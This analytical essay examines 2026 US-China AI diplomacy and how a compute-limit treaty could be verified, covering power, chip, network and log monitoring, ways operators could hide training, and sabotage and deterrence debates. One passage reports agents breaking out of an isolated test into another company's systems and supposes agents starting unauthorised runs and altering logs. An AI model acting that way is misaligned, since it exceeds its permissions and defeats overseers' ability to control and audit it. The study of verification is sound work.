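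Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed two agreements on AI. The governments would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and establish a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and described China's one-page statement as light on details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that there was no formal AI agreement.

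The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, still used "artificial intelligence" in its announcement.

On 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the channel was still largely undefined. Bessent had said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a channel could help if a model escaped its developer's control, but it was not designed to handle a complaint about the other side's conduct, such as the one against Moonshot (a later section covers procedures for that). It also relies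 on governments to report their own failures to a rival, and they may hesitate if they do not know how the rival will respond.

Summit diplomacy survived the accusations partly because neither government had to give up a model, a chip or a training run, and both wanted to preserve a truce in their trade war. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A treaty that imposed real limits would give the accused more reason to hide violations and the accuser more reason to leave, so it might not survive similar accusations.

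### What November produced

Bessent expected the November dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

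Bessent described the most specific result the following day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

| Subject | What the governments announced | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Regular talks on risks and benefits | Whether the November round exchanged any testing methods |
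| Incident channel | Prompt warnings about serious incidents | What counts as serious, who staffs the channel, what follows a warning |
| Guardrails | A "minimum" set | What they are and whom they bind |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | Which decisions count, and how much a human must check |

The United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described the disagreements over chips and export controls as unresolved.

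The promise about military decisions is the closest the two countries have come to a mutual commitment on AI that one could accuse the other of breaking. A violation would be very hard to prove, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target.

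## What would make evidence of an AI violation ambiguous

The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi announced in November 2026 put no public limit on AI development, so neither country can yet accuse the other of exceeding one. Most detailed proposals would limit computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and inspectors can count the chips that perform it.

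Under a hypothetical agreement, the United States and China must declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP in advance and let the other side monitor it. Smaller runs are legal and need no declaration. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a similar agreement as a test case but does not specify the threshold. From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban training above limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft agreement aims to halt progress towards superintelligent AI.

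### How long a violation takes

If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100 during training, then *N* chips need 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × *N*) seconds to reach the limit.

| Chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years |

An operator could also spread 100,000 chips over ten sites. In 29 days, each site would perform 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit. Together the sites would reach the limit, but an inspector who judged each one alone would find nothing illegal. The agreement would therefore have to define when work at separate sites counts as one run, and the accuser would need evidence connecting the sites.

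The accuser would also have to be quick. Daley points out that if a government detects a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the detection comes too late to serve as a warning.

### What each signal would show

**Chip inventories** show who has enough hardware to break the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. But a missing chip may be broken, in storage, or used for ordinary business by someone who bought it from a smuggler. Iraq also failed to account for weapons that it no longer had.

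In a 2024 MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could set up a chip registry and physical inspections within a year. They expected chips that report their own location to take two to four years, and doubted that existing chips could resist tampering by a state.

**Power and heat** can reveal a large site from outside. A site with 10,000 H100s needs a cooling plant big enough to stand out in satellite images. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. But the images do not show what the computers are doing. Some American cryptocurrency mines draw as much as 500 MW, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

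A fast meter on a site's power supply can help show whether its chips are training a model. When many chips train one model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method for detecting this cycle in simulated readings. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. But servers that process users' prompts in batches can produce a similar cycle, as can a faulty control system. A battery between the chips and the meter could also hide training by flattening the cycle. An operator who installed one could say it was there to protect the electricity grid, a reasonable purpose because grid operators already treat these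 power swings as an engineering problem.

Total energy use is a poor guide to how much computation took place, because the operator controls how much energy each operation uses, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

Measurements at the chip are more precise. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Their method falsely flagged about 3% of innocent work, and its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. When the recordings left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor raised false alarms almost constantly. Kimpson tested one chip, and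 Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight together, so their error rates may not hold for a site with 10,000 chips.

**Network traffic** can show whether chips are working together. Chips that train one model exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose network taps that would copy the data passing between chips so that analysts could compare it with the declared work. Both sides would vet these devices. Heavy traffic between two sites might mean that they are training a model together, but it could also be a backup, a copy of a finished model or a service that generates video. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, but not undeclared clusters.

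**Logs** would let an operator show how its chips were used and that too little chip time remains for a hidden run. Gaps in the logs need not be suspicious, since jobs crash, technicians take machines offline, and some AI companies promise customers not to keep records of their data. A military user may refuse to describe its work. Companies already log their experiments, but a rival would want records that the company could not have altered, and current chips are probably not secure enough to guarantee that a government hasn't tampered with the records.

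**Re-running samples** can test the logs. The operator supplies the code and data for part of a declared job, and a data centre that both sides trust reruns that part. Even an accurately declared job may fail to match, because chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. A model's output can also depend on which other requests the chip was processing at the time. Baker and colleagues believe that engineers can remove all these causes for everyday use of a model, mainly by recording the random choices and fixing the order and precision of the arithmetic. A perfect match confirms only that the declared work took place.

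In mid-2026 the engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot that combined re-running with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A second company, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack its test equipment. These trials are useful, but they are far from a system that two rival governments would trust.

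### Legal training and illegal training

Most of these methods look for training, which the agreement allows below the limit. Correctly detecting training therefore does not prove a violation, and the accuser must also show how large the run was. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations in March, then trains the same model with another 6 × 10^25 in September. Whether it has broken the rule depends on whether the text treats this as one run or two, much as the legality of Russia's RS-24 depended on what counted as a new missile.

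The line between training a model and using it is also unclear. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026 points out. Developers often improve a model by having it attempt thousands of problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. While the model produces those attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without new training if it spends more computation on reasoning before it answers.

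Distributed training makes the size of a run harder to establish. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would together have the 100,000 chips in the first example. If several companies owned them, an inspector might have correct figures for every site and still not know whether the sites were carrying out one banned run or twenty legal ones.

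Efficiency gains create doubt even when monitoring works perfectly. Suppose that an American company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 declared operations, and a Chinese company then released an equally capable one without declaring anything. American officials might infer a secret run, but, as with Kimi K3, the model's quality would not show how its developer had made it. If the Chinese company had found a way to train with a quarter of the computation, it would have used only 5 × 10^25 operations and broken no rule. To prove this, it would have to reveal the method, which might be its most valuable secret.

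As methods improve, the limit goes out of date. If the parties leave it at 10^26 FLOP, a country may eventually build a model the agreement was meant to prevent and still comply with it, and its rival may treat this as cheating. If they lower it, violations become easier to hide. At 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days, and 100 chips, which fit in a 12-metre container, would reach it in 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like the equipment on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. They conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limit falls.

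### Who ordered the run?

A government might carry out a hidden run as policy. A company might exceed the limit to beat its competitors and hide this from its government, or AI agents with access to the company's servers might start or extend a run without permission. The computation would look the same in each case, but a rival government would probably respond differently to a deliberate plan than to poor control over a company.

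According to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated. If agents did the same to a data centre in a rival country, that country's government could not easily tell whether someone had ordered the attack.

A guilty government could blame a company or a runaway AI, which is also what an innocent government would do. How the government acts after the accusation is some evidence of whether it ordered the run, because it has less reason to protect a run it did not order. Witnesses might also report a large secret project, and Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about one, including researchers, senior officials, data-centre staff and suppliers. But a run started by AI agents might have few or no human witnesses, and agents capable of starting it might also be able to change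 the logs. The accuser's intelligence about who was responsible could be forged, or it could come from a chatbot's mistake, as the 2026 report on the Chinese ship did.

### Counting the false alarms

Suppose inspectors check each of 200 sites once a month, and each check of an honest site has a 1% chance of a false alarm. They would make 2,400 checks a year and should expect 24 false alarms even if everyone complied. About 87% of months would have at least one. Two hundred is not a large number of sites, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

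If one site cheated during the year and a check caught it, only one of the 25 alarms would be true. The guilty party could cite the 24 false alarms to cast doubt on the true one.

Even a low error rate may produce many false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on a full day of power readings. Applied to 200 sites every day for a year, that rate would produce 73 false alarms.

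Inspectors could wait until two signals both indicated a violation before they raised an alarm. If the errors were independent, two checks with a 1% error rate would both be wrong about an honest site only once in 10,000 checks, or about once in four years. But real errors are often linked. An unrecorded repair could leave a gap in the log and an odd power reading on the same afternoon. Inspectors would also miss more violations, because if each signal catches 90% of them independently, both together catch only 81%. Baker and colleagues try to reduce the risk of linked errors by combining six kinds of evidence that depend on different equipment and people: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

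### Why a state might refuse a closer look

Inspectors could clear up many alarms by entering the site, but the state that owns it may have good reasons to keep them out. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but that transparency can also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. If assurance requires more transparency than a state can safely give, the two sides can't reach an agreement even though both would prefer one.

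Daley, summarising their argument, says the conflict is worst where satellites are not enough and where banned and permitted work happen in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI data centres fall between the two. They are large and need a lot of power, but one cluster may serve paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector measuring a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work.

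Daley argues that limits on access and demands for assurance reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Inspectors can provide it only with more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis could make this worse. Inspectors might use it to find a hidden run in limited data, but they might also use it to work out a laboratory's research schedule from the same data. A state also has to consider what future systems could extract from records it hands over today.

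Daley's historical example is the test ban negotiations of early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections were also a chance to spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from the science. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

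The argument is plausible, but it describes a tendency that governments have sometimes overcome. In the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union opened missile bases and nuclear test sites to each other. Soviet leaders by then wanted agreements enough to accept the exposure. Daley proposes designing monitoring systems that let the inspected state check what information leaves the building, and having both countries test them together before their negotiating positions harden. He admits that whether this would work against a determined government is still conjecture.

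### The optimists' reply

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues accept most of these difficulties. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that efficiency improves quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover that work too. They conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

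Their plan tries to avoid the conflict between transparency and security by having machines do the inspecting. Equipment in each data centre would record a cryptographic commitment for every job, a short string that is tied to the job's exact data and code but doesn't reveal them. Later the operator would submit the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. The computers there would check that the data matched the commitment, test whether the job had followed the rules and report only the result. This could settle disputes about declared work without giving either side the other's code. Nobody had built such a data centre when they wrote, and they list its security among the problems that still need research.

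Scher and Thiergart are hopeful for a different reason. They agree that most of the technical methods need years of development, but think governments could verify many agreements at short notice because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could divide a site into groups of about 128 chips and restrict the connections between them. The groups could still answer customers' questions but would exchange data with each other too slowly to take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. But the restriction would hamper legitimate services that handle images or video.

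In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) go further and propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to work logs, code and internal messages. These inspectors could resolve many of the doubts described above, for example by asking an engineer why a log had a gap or reading the research that made a training run cheaper. The inspections would expose each country's companies almost completely to a rival, which Choussat and Khoja consider acceptable because governments can already steal most of these secrets. They may be right about the theft, but a government that knows its secrets are being stolen may prefer to improve its security rather than admit inspectors.

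Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, they write that the available methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

Inspectors and neutral data centres can check only the sites they know about. To find the others, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips each country declares, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. Production records should work well for new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. They would help less with the million or so existing chips whose owners nobody has identified.

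## Sabotage or strikes against a suspected AI project

A government that suspects a hidden training run but cannot get inspectors to it may try to stop the run. Such preventive action uses sabotage or force to keep a rival from gaining a capability, when no attack is imminent. Israel took such action against Syria's reactor, and some strategists expect the great powers to take it against one another's AI projects.

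### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argued that a state racing to build it alone would threaten every other great power, because it might come to dominate them or lose control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. They might start with espionage, then covertly interfere with training, and finally bomb data centres. Since sabotage is fairly easy, they believed the leading AI powers were already in this position.

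The name recalls mutual assured destruction, where neither of two nuclear powers dares attack because the other could still retaliate and destroy it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post summarising the proposal, lists measures to keep the AI version stable. States would tell each other in advance how they might escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

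Nuclear deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) require different evidence. Nuclear powers tolerate each other's arsenals and threaten to punish their use, so a government has to recognise an attack. Under MAIM, it has to recognise a research project that is becoming dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone. A mistaken judgement about a rival's progress could be enough to trigger sabotage.

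Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the theory of MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker. He thinks it 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that MAIM will slow AI development, which is much weaker than the original claim that it already governs the great powers' behaviour.

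These probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51% if each were 80%, and 13% if each were 50%. Delaney also points out that the claims affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

### How much proof a strike requires

A simple calculation shows why a government might act on weak evidence. Suppose that preventive action works with probability *e*, prevents harm *H* if the threat is real, and costs the attacker *C* whether the threat is real or not. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the expected benefit is *peH*, and acting pays when

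*p* > *C* / (*eH*).

With *e* = 0.5 and *C* = 10, a government facing a harm of 100 should act only if it thinks the threat is at least 20% likely to be real. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold drops to 2%. A government that believes AI will give the winner a decisive and lasting lead may therefore act on evidence that it would consider far too weak in a dispute over an ordinary weapon.

When the threshold is this low, monitoring may be unable to clear an innocent state. The hypothetical system described earlier detects 80% of violations and gives a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases. If a government begins with a 10% suspicion and the system detects nothing, the probability of cheating falls to 2.3%. That is still above the 2% threshold, so by this rule the government should attack even after a clean report.

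Cheap methods lower the threshold further. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that some ways of attacking an AI project need very little investment, and that a state has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it will probably fail. For example, if a covert operation costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of preventing a harm of 1,000 units, it is worth attempting when the threat is more than 1% likely to be real.

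### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the value of *H*. Suppose a government thinks a rival's success has a 10% chance of doing it 1,000 units of harm and a 90% chance of doing it 100. The expected harm is then 190, and the threshold for attacking is 10.5%, about half what it would be if the harm were certain to be 100. Officials who agree about the evidence from a suspect site could still disagree about attacking it if they expect different amounts of harm from a rival's success.

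There are good reasons to doubt the highest values. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people on a wide range of tasks. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, isolate its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also finds that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

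A state that expects to catch up quickly also has less to lose. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies go first, steal what it can of their research and then put the technology to better use. But he stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government convinced that it is about to lose everything may attack even if Fearon's analysis is correct.

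The risk of retaliation increases *C*. If an attack carries a 5% risk of a war with losses of 1,000, that adds 50 to *C*. Hidden copies make success less likely, because a finished model is a file that its owner can store elsewhere, and a copy would survive the destruction of the computers that trained the model.

| What the government assumes | *C* | *e* | *H* | Acting pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
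| Limited threat | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 20% |
| Decisive AI lead | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Decisive lead, with a 5% risk of war | 60 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 12% |
| Decisive lead, the same risk of war and an even chance that a copy survives | 60 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 24% |
| Limited threat, with a 5% risk of war | 60 | 0.5 | 100 | never pays |

A modest risk of war thus restrains an attacker more than any likely improvement in the evidence would. But the risk only restrains a government that takes it seriously, and a government that expects its sabotage to stay secret may ignore it.

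The calculation also compares acting only with doing nothing, but a government can often wait and gather more evidence. In the table's second row, with *p* at 10%, an immediate attack is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 10, or 40. Suppose an inspection would show within a month whether the project is real, but a real project has a 10% chance of finishing or moving out of reach in that time. Waiting and then attacking only a real project is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × (500 − 10), or about 44. Waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above 18%. Rapid progress in AI could raise it that high, and waiting for an inspection is no help if the rival refuses it.

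If the suspected state works out that its rival will attack over a 2% chance of cheating, it has reason to hide its data centres, prepare to retaliate or attack first. It also has less reason to keep an AI restraint agreement, since compliance would not protect it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Each side's preparations would then give the other more reason to be suspicious.

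### When should a rival act?

Delaney collected objections to MAIM from researchers at RAND, MIRI and his own think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, along with a reply by Hendrycks and a colleague. One objection is that a rival would have no clear event to act on. A nuclear strike happens at a definite moment, but AI improves gradually. Even the trigger strategists suggest most often, AI systems speeding up their own development, would come by degrees. The leading state could add computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war.

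Defenders of MAIM answer that a vague threat can still deter. NATO countries have not specified what a Russian aircraft must do before they shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. This argument works for a state that is testing its rival's patience, but less well for one that wants to avoid an attack and cannot tell which of its training runs would provoke one.

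They also say that a rival could show what it will not tolerate by escalating gradually, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. But minor sabotage is usually covert. The victim may mistake it for a technical fault and miss the warning, while an attacker who admits to it loses the protection of secrecy.

A rival also needs to know how far the project has got. Delaney expects China to follow American work closely, because American companies probably can't keep its spies out. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a study, already circulated inside the White House, which found that all the new American data centres were exposed to Chinese spying.

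Even with stolen files, China would not know how a model will affect the balance of power, which Delaney considers much harder to predict. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might see the progress and dismiss it. An analyst with the opposite bias could read the same files as proof of an imminent threat. Intelligence on Iran had a similar gap, since it covered the country's uranium far better than its leaders' intentions.

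Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race might therefore be safer. Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Transparency would reduce miscalculation even if Brundage is right about speed, but states in a close race have little reason to offer it.

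### Dispersed or exposed data centres

A state that fears sabotage can spread its training over many sites or move it underground. Delaney lists this as a reason attacks might fail to stop American development. He also gives the counterargument that AI computing is now highly concentrated and dispersing it would take years and a lot of money. That delay might be enough for the attacker, since it would give China time to catch up.

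The reply is sound for the largest projects, but it gets weaker as developers learn to train across separate sites and do more with less computation. Dispersal would also make any agreement harder to verify. If a threat of sabotage meant to restrain AI development led developers to disperse, it could leave rivals knowing less about their work.

For this reason, supporters of MAIM would like data centres to remain somewhat exposed. Delaney thinks the policies that would suit them include building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see in. The second policy would be hard for any government to accept, because weak security would let in criminals and hostile states as easily as a rival acting in self-defence. Mueller adds that most American AI computing belongs to several private companies,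 which would make deliberate exposure hard to arrange and politically difficult.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But the attack came during an existing war and hit a company's buildings in countries without nuclear weapons, so it is poor evidence of whether China or the United States would bomb the other's territory to stop a training run.

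Delaney gives several reasons to think they would not. Nuclear powers have never fought a major direct war with each other. AI computing is closely tied to the wider economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on it as much broader than the attacker intended. Cyberattacks are now a familiar part of international rivalry, but bombing another great power's civilian computers would be a radical break with past practice.

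On the other side, he argues that ideas about what is acceptable can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. He also expects the American public to care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, which should make the government willing to negotiate. China could help by limiting its own AI development, since the United States would probably escalate if China kept racing while sabotaging American projects. But hawks in Washington might regard any concession as submission, and the United States might dismiss China's threats as bluffs, since China has often issued "final warnings" and then done nothing.

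Threats to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is already behind. Mueller compares the exchange to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen in chess, because each side would lose data centres but the leader's are worth more. A threat of nuclear retaliation for a minor or ambiguous attack would be more frightening, but nobody would believe it. Some level of violence between sabotage and open bombardment would lead to war. Neither government, not even the one attacked, can know in advance what that level is.

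### Accident or sabotage?

A state that suffers covert sabotage may never learn of it. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as broken chips and software errors, and a model may behave badly because its developers trained it badly. Fearon writes in Kreps and colleagues that once a rival may have penetrated a country's computers, commanders cannot tell whether the rival or their own side caused a military system to fail. He thinks this could make peace slightly more likely, since it makes everyone less confident that they can carry out a complex operation.

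The effect on an AI restraint agreement is likely to be worse. Suppose a country's developers have 100 serious failures in a year, two of them caused by a rival. If investigators recognise sabotage 80% of the time and wrongly diagnose it in 5% of ordinary faults, they would report on average about 1.6 real cases and 4.9 false ones, so about three-quarters of their accusations would be wrong. If the government retaliated after each accusation, the rival would usually see an unprovoked attack and might answer it, as happens in tit-for-tat when players sometimes misread each other's moves.

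An attacker could exploit this doubt without doing any damage. Delaney mentions that China might claim to have planted hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if the claim were false, the United States might no longer trust the model with military work, and it would have to search for code that might not exist. An intelligence agency could also mistake the false claim for an admission of real sabotage.

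An attacker that expects to remain anonymous is hard to deter. Mueller observes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less, though that matters little if they are very easy to repeat. He thinks better methods of tracing attacks are clearly worthwhile, because they discourage sabotage without threatening anyone. They would also help an innocent government, if the victim shared enough of its findings for others to check them.

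Covert sabotage also removes the chance of correcting a mistake. When the United States accused China over the *Yinhe*, China could deny the charge and invite an inspection. A state that secretly damages a rival's training run makes no accusation, so the rival has no chance to respond with records showing the run was legal. The saboteur may go on believing it stopped a violation, and the sabotage has damaged some of the evidence that could have proved it wrong.

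### The CNAS proposals and the Chinese response

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the August 2026 report from CNAS. He asks how the United States and China would behave if AGI were close, without predicting that it will arrive. He recommends an exercise in which officials would play out when and how the United States might try to keep China from developing it. He also wants diplomatic channels with China, better ways to track the resources that go into AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

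At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. His report raises the possibility of striking before China has achieved AGI. News coverage focused on the possible strikes, but Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, also quotes a passage suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

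His suggestion about intelligence is sensible, because officials who decide before a crisis what they would need to know will find it harder to lower that standard during one. President Bush held to such a standard over the Syrian reactor in 2007. For AI, officials would need to state how they would recognise a dangerous project and how likely a strike would be to stop it. They might well conclude that no intelligence they could realistically obtain would justify the risk. CNAS acknowledges that AGI might arrive without any distinct or observable moment, which would leave officials without an obvious trigger for a strike.

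RAND has already run similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series built around a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players act as the president's senior security advisers and must recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such a game can reveal that advisers with the same briefing want different levels of proof. It is a less reliable guide to what a president would order, because the players don't face the consequences of a war.

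Planning strikes in public can do harm because China hears the plans too. The Chinese-language site 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) conceded that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason for war. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who thought it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how somebody might use them in future. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, commented in 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the proposal to American anxiety.

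Neither of these media commentaries represented the Chinese government. Chinese military planners may still respond to Stokes's proposals by moving important computing to places that American intelligence cannot easily see. If American analysts later found such a site, they would have to decide whether China was hiding a forbidden project or protecting a legal one.

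## Procedures for handling a disputed accusation

A government that sees signs of a forbidden weapon or a hidden training run can first ask the other side about it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it can demand an inspection, show its evidence to others, impose penalties or leave the agreement.

### Asking in private

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with that year's two arms agreements, the ABM Treaty and an interim deal that stopped both sides from building more silos for long-range missiles. Each government sent a commissioner and advisers to private meetings in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission's remit included "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so either side could raise a doubt without alleging a violation.

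One early dispute was a false alarm. In 1973 the United States found the Soviet Union building silos of a new design at several missile bases. Soviet officials said these were hardened launch-control posts. According to a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the United States checked this answer against new intelligence, accepted it and closed the matter in 1977. In another case, a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, which might have been a first step towards a banned missile defence. The Soviets denied it, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

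The Soviets complained in turn that large shelters over American missile silos hid them from satellites. The United States said that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it shrank them by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up such doubts before outsiders concluded that the agreements were "coming unglued". He was not a neutral witness, because he had helped to run the commission and the Senate was considering a new treaty that would rely on it. But both governments did change their conduct after these talks, and neither had to confess to anything.

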